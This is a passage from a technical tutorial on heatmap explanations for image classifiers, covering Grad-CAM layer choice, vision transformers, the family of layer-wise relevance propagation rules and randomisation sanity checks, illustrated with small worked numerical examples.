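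Choosing an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but usually a worse map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation deteriorated steadily towards the earlier layers of VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but much more where the network shrinks its grid, and maps from the earlier stages failed to locate the target cat or dog. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) measured the average drop, the percentage by which the model's confidence falls when the input contains only what the heatmap highlights. Grad-CAM's average drop rose from 44.53% to 72.89% and then 83.80% as layers closer to the input were used.

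Averaging explains much of this. Each filter gets a single weight, but filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur all over a picture and matter in only some places. If Grad-CAM were applied to the pixels themselves, there would be only three weights, for red, green and blue, and the heatmap would be little more than a black-and-white version of the photograph. Something similar happens in the four-pixel example, where the feature map is a copy of the picture.

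A ResNet's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are the same at the last convolutional layer, where the guarantee holds. At earlier layers the maps can differ, and the guarantee has not been proven for either.

### One class at a time

A Grad-CAM map concerns one class score, but the predicted class depends on how the scores compare. Suppose the four-pixel classifier has a second class with weights (1, 0, 3, 0). Its score is 5, so the first class wins by one point. The average weight is again 1, so both classes have the same Grad-CAM map, (2, 1, 1, 0), and the maps don't show why the first class won. The scores differ because pixel 2 adds 4 points to the first class and none to the second, while pixel 3 adds 3 points to the second class and none to the first.

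A map for a class can also look convincing when the model assigns that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to the alteration, but it also means that someone who saw only that map could not tell that the model had predicted "airliner".

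In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) propose explaining the difference between scores instead, which is discussed with the other defences. Averaging is still a problem with the difference. In the two-class example, its weights are (0, 4, −3, −1), which average to zero, so the map would be blank.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and have no convolutional feature maps after that step. They represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and many add a class token, from which the last layer computes the scores. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers usually arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each position in the list as one feature map. However, because the tokens exchange information at every layer, a patch's token may already contain information from anywhere in the picture.

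*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places within each layer where one could take the "feature maps". The weights can come from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. For ViT-B/16, a standard 12-layer model, these choices alone allow 144 heatmaps of the same picture and class.

Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The last layer, the usual choice in a convolutional network, was often a poor choice. The final classification step uses only the class token, so the patch tokens can't affect the score after the last exchange of information between tokens. Their gradients are zero from that point on, so a map weighted by them is blank. Middle layers often gave more plausible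 maps, though a map that marks the dog isn't necessarily faithful.

Researchers could therefore pick the most convincing map, deliberately or not, and readers often couldn't tell which one they had picked. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their version or stated that they followed earlier work on transformers. The sample comes from open-access computer-vision conferences, NeurIPS and one engineering journal, so the proportions may differ in medical journals.

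## LRP: how the score is divided among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backwards from the output to the pixels. The share a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance. Positive relevance represents evidence for the class, and negative relevance represents evidence against it. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

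*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for an older type of classifier that counts local patterns in a picture.

### Conservation

Let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$, and $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ the part of it that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below. Bach and colleagues impose two conditions. A neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it has, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from above:

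$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Together they imply conservation, from the output down to the pixels in layer 1:

$$S_c(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares the conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation also makes sums of relevance meaningful. Adding the values for the red, green and blue channels gives one value per pixel, and adding the values in a region gives that region's share of the score. The paper mentions a study that compared the total inside an object's bounding box with the total outside it to measure how much a classifier relied on the background.

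However, many different divisions satisfy conservation. Suppose we brighten the black pixel in the example of the four-pixel classifier with weights (1, 4, 0, −1), which gives the picture x = (2, 1, 1, 1). The contributions are now (2, 4, 0, −1) and the score is 5. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives about (1.43, 2.86, 0, 0.71). These values add up to 5, but pixel 4 gets a positive value, which indicates support for the class, even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues use this division as an example of a map that conserves relevance but is implausible. They define LRP as a set of constraints and leave open which algorithm should satisfy them.

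### The basic rule and gradient times input

The simplest algorithm divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ the bias, then

$$z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij},\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Papers call this rule LRP-0 or LRP-z. For the original picture, (2, 1, 1, 0), it gives (2, 4, 0, 0), which adds up to 6. For the new picture it gives (2, 4, 0, −1), which adds up to 5. The filter in this classifier only copies the pixels, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

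In a ReLU network, applying the basic rule in every layer gives the same map as gradient times input. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_j=a_jc_j$. When a ReLU neuron is on, its activation $a_j$ equals $z_j$, so the two cancel and neuron $i$ receives $a_iw_{ij}c_j$. Adding over the neurons that are on gives

$$R_i=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}c_j$$

By the chain rule, if $c_j$ is the derivative of the score with respect to $a_j$, this sum is the derivative with respect to $a_i$. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, so the factor is 1, which is the derivative of the score with respect to itself. The factor is therefore the derivative in every layer, and each pixel's relevance is its value times its gradient. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) credits the equivalence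 to Ancona and colleagues.

The basic rule thus has the weaknesses of gradient times input, such as giving black pixels no relevance. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rule works well for small networks but gives overly complex maps for deeper ones.

### What happens to the biases

A bias adds to a neuron's output without coming from any input, so someone has to decide what happens to its share. Under the basic rule as written above, the inputs of neuron $j$ receive only

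$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

and the bias absorbs the rest. The map still equals gradient times input, but the pixels no longer add up to the score. Suppose the four-pixel classifier had a bias of 1, which would raise the score of the second picture from 5 to 6. The pixels would still get (2, 4, 0, −1), with 1 point missing.

Bach and colleagues suggest distributing the missing relevance over the inputs. Dividing it equally gives (2.25, 4.25, 0.25, −0.75), so pixel 3 receives some relevance even though its weight is zero. Another option is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which scales the values up to (2.4, 4.8, 0, −1.2). Both versions add up to 6, but neither equals gradient times input. The basic rule both conserves relevance and matches gradient times input only in a network without biases.

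A bias can absorb the entire score. In the earlier saturation example, $S(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the hidden neuron is off at $x=2$, so the whole score comes from the constant 1, which is a bias, and the input receives none of it.

### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

The basic rule can also produce very large values. If a neuron's inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, they add up to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for one input and −99 for the other. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to limit this:

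$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two inputs get 50 and −49.5. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, in this case half, so the total is only approximately conserved. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, almost no relevance reaches the pixels.

Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive contributions, $z_{ij}^+$, and the negative ones, $z_{ij}^-$. In the notation of Montavon and colleagues it is

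$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \beta\ge 0$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the rule assigns twice the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions and $-1$ times its relevance to the negative ones. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the negative term disappears, which gives the z-plus rule.

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus. It gives extra weight to positive contributions:

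$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\left(z_{i'j}+\gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}R_j$$

A $\gamma$ of zero gives the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows the result approaches that of the z-plus rule. The table applies the rules to the second picture, (2, 1, 1, 1), where pixel 4 lowers the class score.

| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
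| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 | −0.83 | 4.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.82 | 3.64 | 0 | −0.45 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Under z-plus, pixel 4 looks the same as pixel 3, which had no effect, but under alpha 2 beta 1, pixel 4 has the second-largest value in the map. The choice of rule therefore determines whether a viewer sees the evidence against the class.

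The value of −5 is also a poor measure of how strong that evidence was. The rule always assigns $\beta$ times the neuron's relevance as negative relevance, however small the negative contributions are. If we dim pixel 4 to 0.01, the pixel lowers the score by only 0.01, but its relevance becomes −5.99. If we set it to exactly 0, no negative contribution is left to receive the negative share, and the software needs a special case to keep the total right. A neuron in a real network has many inputs and will usually have contributions of both signs, so that case should be rare, but the rule still inflates small negative contributions.

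Another problem with z-plus is that a negative class score can reverse the sign of the whole map, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn. For the picture (1, 0, 0, 3), the contributions are (1, 0, 0, −3) and the score is −2. Z-plus assigns the whole −2 to pixel 1, the only pixel that raised the score.

The sign of $\beta$ in the alpha-beta rule differs between papers. Bach and colleagues add the $\beta$ term and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, so "alpha 2, beta 1" is $\alpha=2$, $\beta=-1$ in their paper. They also mention $\alpha=\beta=1/2$, which in their formula gives (0.83, 1.67, 0, 2.5) for the second picture, so the pixel that lowered the score gets the most positive relevance. The later notation requires $\beta\ge 0$, which excludes such settings.

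### The first layer

The inputs of a hidden layer have usually passed through a ReLU and are never negative. Pixels can be negative, since software often subtracts an average brightness before passing them to the network, and they have known limits. Montavon and colleagues give a separate rule for the first layer, where each pixel $x_i$ lies between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$:

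$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\right)}R_j$$

This rule compares each pixel with the value that would contribute least to the neuron's weighted sum, which is the darkest possible value if the weight is positive and the brightest if it is negative. We can apply the rule to the original picture, (2, 1, 1, 0), by leaving out the filter, so that the weighted sum applies directly to the pixels, and letting brightness range from 0 to 2. The four comparisons give (2, 4, 0, 2). Scaling these values to add up to the score of 6 gives the map (1.5, 3, 0, 1.5).

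The black fourth pixel now gets a quarter of the relevance, because a bright pixel there would have lowered the score. So this rule can mark a black ball on a white background, which the basic rule cannot. But relevance no longer measures how much a pixel added to the score, since pixel 4 added nothing.

Some researchers use the flat rule in the first layer instead. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of their values or weights. With a three-by-three filter, it spreads each neuron's relevance over nine positions, which makes the map smoother and less precise.

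### Deep Taylor decomposition

Proportional division is plausible, but it doesn't justify ignoring negative contributions, as z-plus does. The main theoretical argument for z-plus is deep Taylor decomposition.

A Taylor decomposition compares the picture with a root point, a similar input for which the score is zero. A pixel's relevance is the difference between its values in the picture and at the root point, multiplied by the score's derivative at the root point. This works badly for a whole network because a suitable root point is hard to find. Bach and colleagues note that the nearest one may look identical to the original picture, which makes the differences uninformative. A root point found by following a straight line towards a picture of another class may not resemble a real image.

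Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this by treating one neuron at a time. The second picture, with contributions (2, 4, 0, −1), shows the steps that Montavon and colleagues describe:

1. Keep the inputs with zero or negative weights, pixels 3 and 4, as they are.
2. Shrink pixels 1 and 2 by a common factor until the neuron's output is zero. Their contributions add up to 6 and pixel 4 contributes −1, so the factor is 1/6.
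3. Multiply each pixel's change by its weight. Pixel 1 changed by 1.67 and has a weight of 1, which gives 1.67. Pixel 2 changed by 0.83 and has a weight of 4, which gives 3.33.

The result is (1.67, 3.33, 0, 0), the same as z-plus gives. Montavon and colleagues show that the results match for any ReLU neuron with a zero or negative bias, if its relevance is its activation times a positive constant. They then repeat the argument for the layer below, where the multiplier is only approximately constant, but they argue that it depends very indirectly on the neuron's own activation.

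One objection is that the answer depends on the root point. If we shrink all four pixels together towards zero, the same calculation gives (2, 4, 0, −1), as the basic rule does. Montavon and colleagues chose a search path that guarantees positive relevance, so the theory can't show that negative evidence is unimportant.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Many trained networks have some positive biases, but Montavon and colleagues recommend forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. They also recommend average pooling instead of the max pooling that VGG uses. For a standard pre-trained network, the derivation is at best approximate, and the argument that the factor is nearly constant doesn't bound the error.

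The rules from deep Taylor decomposition do have a practical advantage, which is that small changes to the picture cause smaller jumps in the map. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\big)$$

Gradient times input gives (1.01, 0) for the inputs (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) for the inputs (1, 1.01), so all the credit switches from one input to the other. For the same two pairs, z-plus gives (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51). In tests on a digit classifier, the deep Taylor maps also changed more smoothly as a digit moved across the picture.

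The drawback of this smoothness is that z-plus can give part of the score to an input even when a small change to that input would not affect the output. For the inputs (3, 1), it gives (2.5, 0.5), although only the first input affects the output locally. The division also depends on how the network computes the function. For positive inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ also equals the larger input, but z-plus gives (2, 1) for the same inputs (3, 1). Gradient times input gives (3, 0) for both networks.

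### Different rules in different layers

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the usual practice has since become a composite, with different rules for different layers:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, researchers use the basic rule or the epsilon rule with a small constant.
- In the convolutional layers, they use the alpha-beta rule, usually with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2.
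- In the first layer, they often use the flat rule or the rule for bounded pixels.

The composite combines rules so that each avoids a weakness of another. The basic rule gives noisy maps when applied through many convolutional layers. The alpha-beta rule gives smooth maps, but when Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied it to every layer of a VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" in the same picture were nearly alike. In the composite, the upper layers first separate the evidence for the two classes, and the alpha-beta rule then passes it down with little noise.

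Researchers had adopted this practice because the maps looked better, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and an older network on about 10,000 pictures from Pascal VOC, where one picture can show several kinds of object. They measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the object's bounding box. They report that the composite was better than a single rule at locating objects and distinguishing classes.

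This measure rates a map higher if it highlights the object, which is only right if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether it does by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object consistently lowered the network's score more. This supports the measure on average, but a faithful map would still get a low rating for a picture where the network relied on the background.

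The flat rule also controls how coarse the map is. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it in the first three convolutional layers, the map marked larger features. When they used it in every convolutional layer, the map resembled one from class activation mapping, except that it could include negative values.

Other researchers choose the rules by numerical search. Montavon and colleagues suggest comparing rules by pixel-flipping, a test that removes the most relevant pixels first and records how fast the score falls. *EVO-LRP* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that optimises the maps for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness. Its composite map is made by subtracting a map for all classes from the map for one class, to remove shared background, and capping the most extreme values. These steps make the picture clearer, but the values no longer have to add up to the class score. A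 method tuned on a test such as pixel-flipping will do well on that test, so the result is weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

### Why the name LRP is not enough

Two papers can both report "LRP" heatmaps but compute different things, because they use different rules. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) uses a composite of the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines the alpha-beta rule with an epsilon of 1, which is large compared with the tiny constants that Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) names z-plus in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, from the documentation of Zennit, a software package for computing such heatmaps, lists z-plus, gamma, flat and the bounded-pixel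 rule as separate options.

Layers that don't compute weighted sums require further choices. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Bach and colleagues pass all the relevance to the largest, whereas Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations. If the activations are 5 and 4.9, the first method gives all the relevance to the position with 5, while the second divides it almost equally.

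A finding about one rule may therefore not hold for another, and the manipulation experiments discussed later used different rules. Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered pictures, used z-plus in every layer except the first, where they used the rule for bounded pixels. Heo and colleagues, who altered the model, used a composite of the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. Neither group directly tested the basic rule, though results for gradient times input apply to that rule in a ReLU network if the bias stays in the denominator.

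### Transformers

The rules above divide a weighted sum with fixed weights, but the weights in a transformer's attention layers depend on the picture. An attention layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture, as in the earlier example of 2 × 3 = 6. Conservation allows a rule to treat the attention weight as a constant and give all 6 points to the other factor, or to give 3 points to each.

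*AttnLRP*, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends LRP to transformers. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) cite it as an example of the gamma rule giving highly faithful explanations, and add that similar methods work for Mamba, a type of network that processes sequences without attention. High faithfulness scores for one set of rules on these networks do not show that z-plus or the epsilon rule is also faithful.

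### How large the values can get, and averages of maps

Binder and colleagues also studied how much LRP values can vary. The chain rule expresses the gradient as a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries depend on the weights, so large weights can produce large gradients. LRP is a similar product, but with the alpha-beta rule the entries are shares that add up to 1 for each neuron, so the overall scale of the weights cancels out.

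If the total relevance is 1, z-plus gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. For a network with $n$ layers and $\beta>0$, the width of the range is at most

$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$$

With $\beta=1$ and 16 layers, this is about 3.2 billion. The bound doesn't depend on the weights, but for a deep network it is far too loose to usefully constrain actual heatmaps. For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues obtain a bound only if $\gamma$ is large enough to keep negative contributions from nearly cancelling the positive ones. The first bound's independence from the weights may explain why some LRP maps change little when researchers randomise a network's weights, which the tests in the next section examine.

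SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies of a picture, and some medical researchers average predictions over copies with altered colours. Binder and colleagues use the bounds to estimate how many maps must be averaged for a stable result. By their formula, about 185 z-plus maps are enough for a pixel's average to be within 0.1 of its long-run value with 95 percent probability. This guarantee is weak because 0.1 is a tenth of the whole picture's relevance, and most pixels have far less.

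Binder and colleagues then measured the stability directly on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they made two sets of noisy copies, averaged the maps in each set, and computed the distance between the two averages. For ResNet-50 with 25 copies per set, the typical distance for the squared gradient was 447 times as large as for z-plus and 69 times as large as for alpha 2 beta 1. Most of this difference came from the different scales of the maps. When they rescaled the averages to the same overall size, the ratios fell to 2.2 and 1.0.

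The rescaled results also depended on the network. For a Swin transformer, z-plus averages over 25 noisy copies were still 3.3 times as stable as those of the squared gradient. Gamma-rule averages were less stable than those of the squared gradient, for which the distance was only 0.3 to 0.4 times as large as for the gamma rule.

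## Tests of whether a heatmap depends on the model and the class

A heatmap can stay stable under noise and still have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Faithfulness is how well a heatmap marks what the model's output depends on. It also differs from plausibility, which is how well the heatmap agrees with where a person would look.

A faithful map can look wrong if the model relies on different features than a person would. The classifier that mistook female doctors for nurses relied on faces and hair, so a faithful map had to mark those, although a person would look at the coat and stethoscope. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) mentions classifiers that mistake a lush, hilly landscape for a herd of sheep, and a faithful map of that mistake would mark the hills. An unfaithful map can also look right.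 For example, the output of an edge detector can look like a reasonable explanation even though it does not depend on the model.

Researchers don't know exactly which pixels a large network relies on, so they test a heatmap's faithfulness indirectly. They randomise the model or explain a different class and check whether the map changes as it should, or they remove pixels and check whether the score does. They also build tasks in which only one part of the image can determine the answer.

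### Randomising the weights and the labels

If a heatmap stays the same when the model's weights become random, it can't explain what the model learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting with the layer next to the output and working down through the network until no trained weights remained. At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest as trained.

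"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test in which networks are trained on shuffled labels from two small data sets, MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, until they reproduce more than 95 percent of those labels. These networks have memorised their training pictures and do no better than chance on new ones. If their heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps don't reflect the relation between pictures and labels.

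Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected when the model was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass and that guided backpropagation fails. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. This produces clean outlines, which remained after the randomisation.

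A network with two hidden neurons illustrates how this can happen:

$$S=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

For the picture (2, 1), both neurons are on. With output weights of 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2). Guided backpropagation drops the second neuron because its output weight is negative, which leaves (1, 1). If we change the output weights to 3 and −2, the gradient becomes (1, 5), but guided backpropagation gives (3, 3), which looks the same as (1, 1) after rescaling.

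Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers they randomised. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the maps identical for the early layers. In their own runs, the maps stayed identical even when they randomised the last layer, so the method still fails the test. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps were among the least changed, as were those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep their SSIM high.

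With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. This happens because multiplying random numbers by a picture gives a noisy copy of the picture. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. LRP's basic rule should behave the same way, because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases.

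Even the plain gradients of an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one random three-by-three filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have an active ReLU. In a uniform area this pattern is the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. It changes only at edges. A heatmap that follows an object's contours is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about the object.

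Passing the test rules out only one kind of failure. Grad-CAM maps depend on the weights, but someone who controls the weights can still manipulate the maps, as a later section describes.

### Why z-plus maps hardly depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues applied the weight test to LRP and found that z-plus maps stayed almost the same even after they randomised convolutional layers. The maps also barely depended on the class, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found for the alpha-beta rule. For a picture with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Their explanation has five steps:

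1. For a given picture, z-plus divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in fixed shares. We can write these shares as a matrix with one column per upper neuron. No share is negative, and each column adds up to 1.
2. Passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. The class affects only the relevance that enters at the top.
3. Each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of earlier columns. Averages lie between the values that went into them, so the columns become more alike.
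4. After many layers, all columns point in nearly the same direction. A matrix whose columns all do so has rank 1, and it returns the same pattern for any input, apart from its scale and sign.
5. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and the class being explained determines which top neuron all the relevance starts at. In each layer, the first neuron passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second, while the second neuron passes 40 percent to the first and 60 percent to the second. One layer down, the first neuron has 70 percent of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron, and 40 percent if it started at the second. After two layers these figures are 61 and 52 percent, and after five they are 57.2 and 57.0 percent, so the class has almost no effect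 on the result.

The proof concerns an infinite sequence of matrices and excludes some cases, such as columns that share no inputs. In a convolutional layer, distant neurons share no inputs, so the columns become alike more slowly than in a fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect on 200 ImageNet pictures. They fed two sets of random relevance values into an upper layer, passed both down to the early layers, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999.

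Negative shares can prevent this. If one neuron passes 150 percent of its relevance to the first neuron in the next layer and −50 percent to the second, and the other neuron does the reverse, the gap between the two starting points doubles in every layer. But having some negative shares isn't always enough, as the results for different LRP rules show.

| LRP rule | Result in the tests of Sixt and colleagues |
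|---|---|
| Basic | Escapes, since it follows the gradient |
| Z-plus | Converges to nearly the same map for every class |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | Also converges |
| Alpha 5, beta 4 | Converges less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of basic and alpha-beta | Partly escapes on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50 |

In the composite, several of VGG-16's fully connected layers use the basic rule, so changing the class can still make whole regions brighter or dimmer. It can't change which details stand out within a region, because the convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and global average pooling then gives every position the same starting values. By the same reasoning, the epsilon rule with a tiny constant should behave like the basic rule, and the gamma rule should come closer to z-plus as $\gamma$ grows.

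Grad-CAM and SimpleGrad avoid the problem because they use the true gradient, whose matrices contain negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Arras and colleagues find it unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike, because an image classifier detects the same features whichever class the map is for and separates the classes only in its last layer. This is a reason to expect some similarity, but it doesn't explain why gradient maps of the same networks differ between classes while z-plus maps don't.

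### Objections to the randomisation test

A method that returned new random noise each time would do extremely well in the weight test, since its maps would never resemble each other. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM, which depends on the covariance of the two maps. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so gradient maps may owe part of their good result to this rather than to faithfulness. Several of these researchers also created LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but the argument holds for any method.

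They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer, trained or random, can make the score depend on it, so the map should leave the lake blank in both cases. In a ResNet, part of the signal also bypasses each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

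Large activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Suppose random weights connect two equally sized groups of activations to a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3 percent. If there are a hundred small activations for every large one, this limit rises to 25 percent.

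Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether the weights have any effect on a map but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their conclusion is convincing for randomised networks, but it doesn't address the cat-and-spaniel comparison, where the network was fully trained and only the class changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the pictures used in these tests. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network may respond to it too. Similar heatmaps from the two networks are therefore little evidence about the heatmap method.

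Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy on this task. In the examples they show, the trained network's maps marked only the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps marked both. This was true of plain gradients and of guided backpropagation, so guided backpropagation passed here after failing on ordinary pictures. That doesn't show that its maps depend on the model in other tasks. Yona and Greenfeld tested neither Grad-CAM nor LRP.

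### The negative-filtering account

The rank-1 argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which fails in a similar way without multiplying non-negative matrices. Zheng and colleagues propose one explanation for both guided backpropagation and z-plus. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as its input. The ordinary gradient adds the weights of some active neurons and subtracts those of others, which leaves a noisy difference. Guided backpropagation and z-plus remove negative terms during the backward pass, which Zheng and colleagues call negative filtering. The remaining weights add up to something that resembles the input.

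The proof covers a network with one layer of many hidden neurons whose random weights favour no direction. The map sums contributions from many of these neurons, and the result is approximately the input picture. Randomising the upper layers changes which neurons the sum includes, but a different large selection gives much the same result. In a trained VGG-16, the maps kept the edges of the bird in the foreground but lost background such as leaves, which doesn't activate the higher layers.

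Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to challenge the rival explanations for why maps survive randomisation. In the first, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that convergence to rank 1 would have made the maps insensitive to this change too. The experiment isn't decisive, because setting so many weights to zero may produce the zero or non-overlapping columns that Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes. In the second, they started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10 percent of a layer's nonzero activations. When they started from the higher layers, the two maps were almost the same, so large activations can't be the whole explanation.

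They interpret these maps as showing which input information the network uses, not as importance scores. The theorem about random networks is a reason to read heatmaps cautiously. If the object is recognisable in an untrained network's map, a recognisable object in a trained network's map is not much evidence of what the training achieved.

### Removing pixels

Randomisation tests say nothing about whether the highlighted pixels matter to the trained model. Pixel-flipping tests this by removing the pixels or patches with the highest heatmap values first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score:

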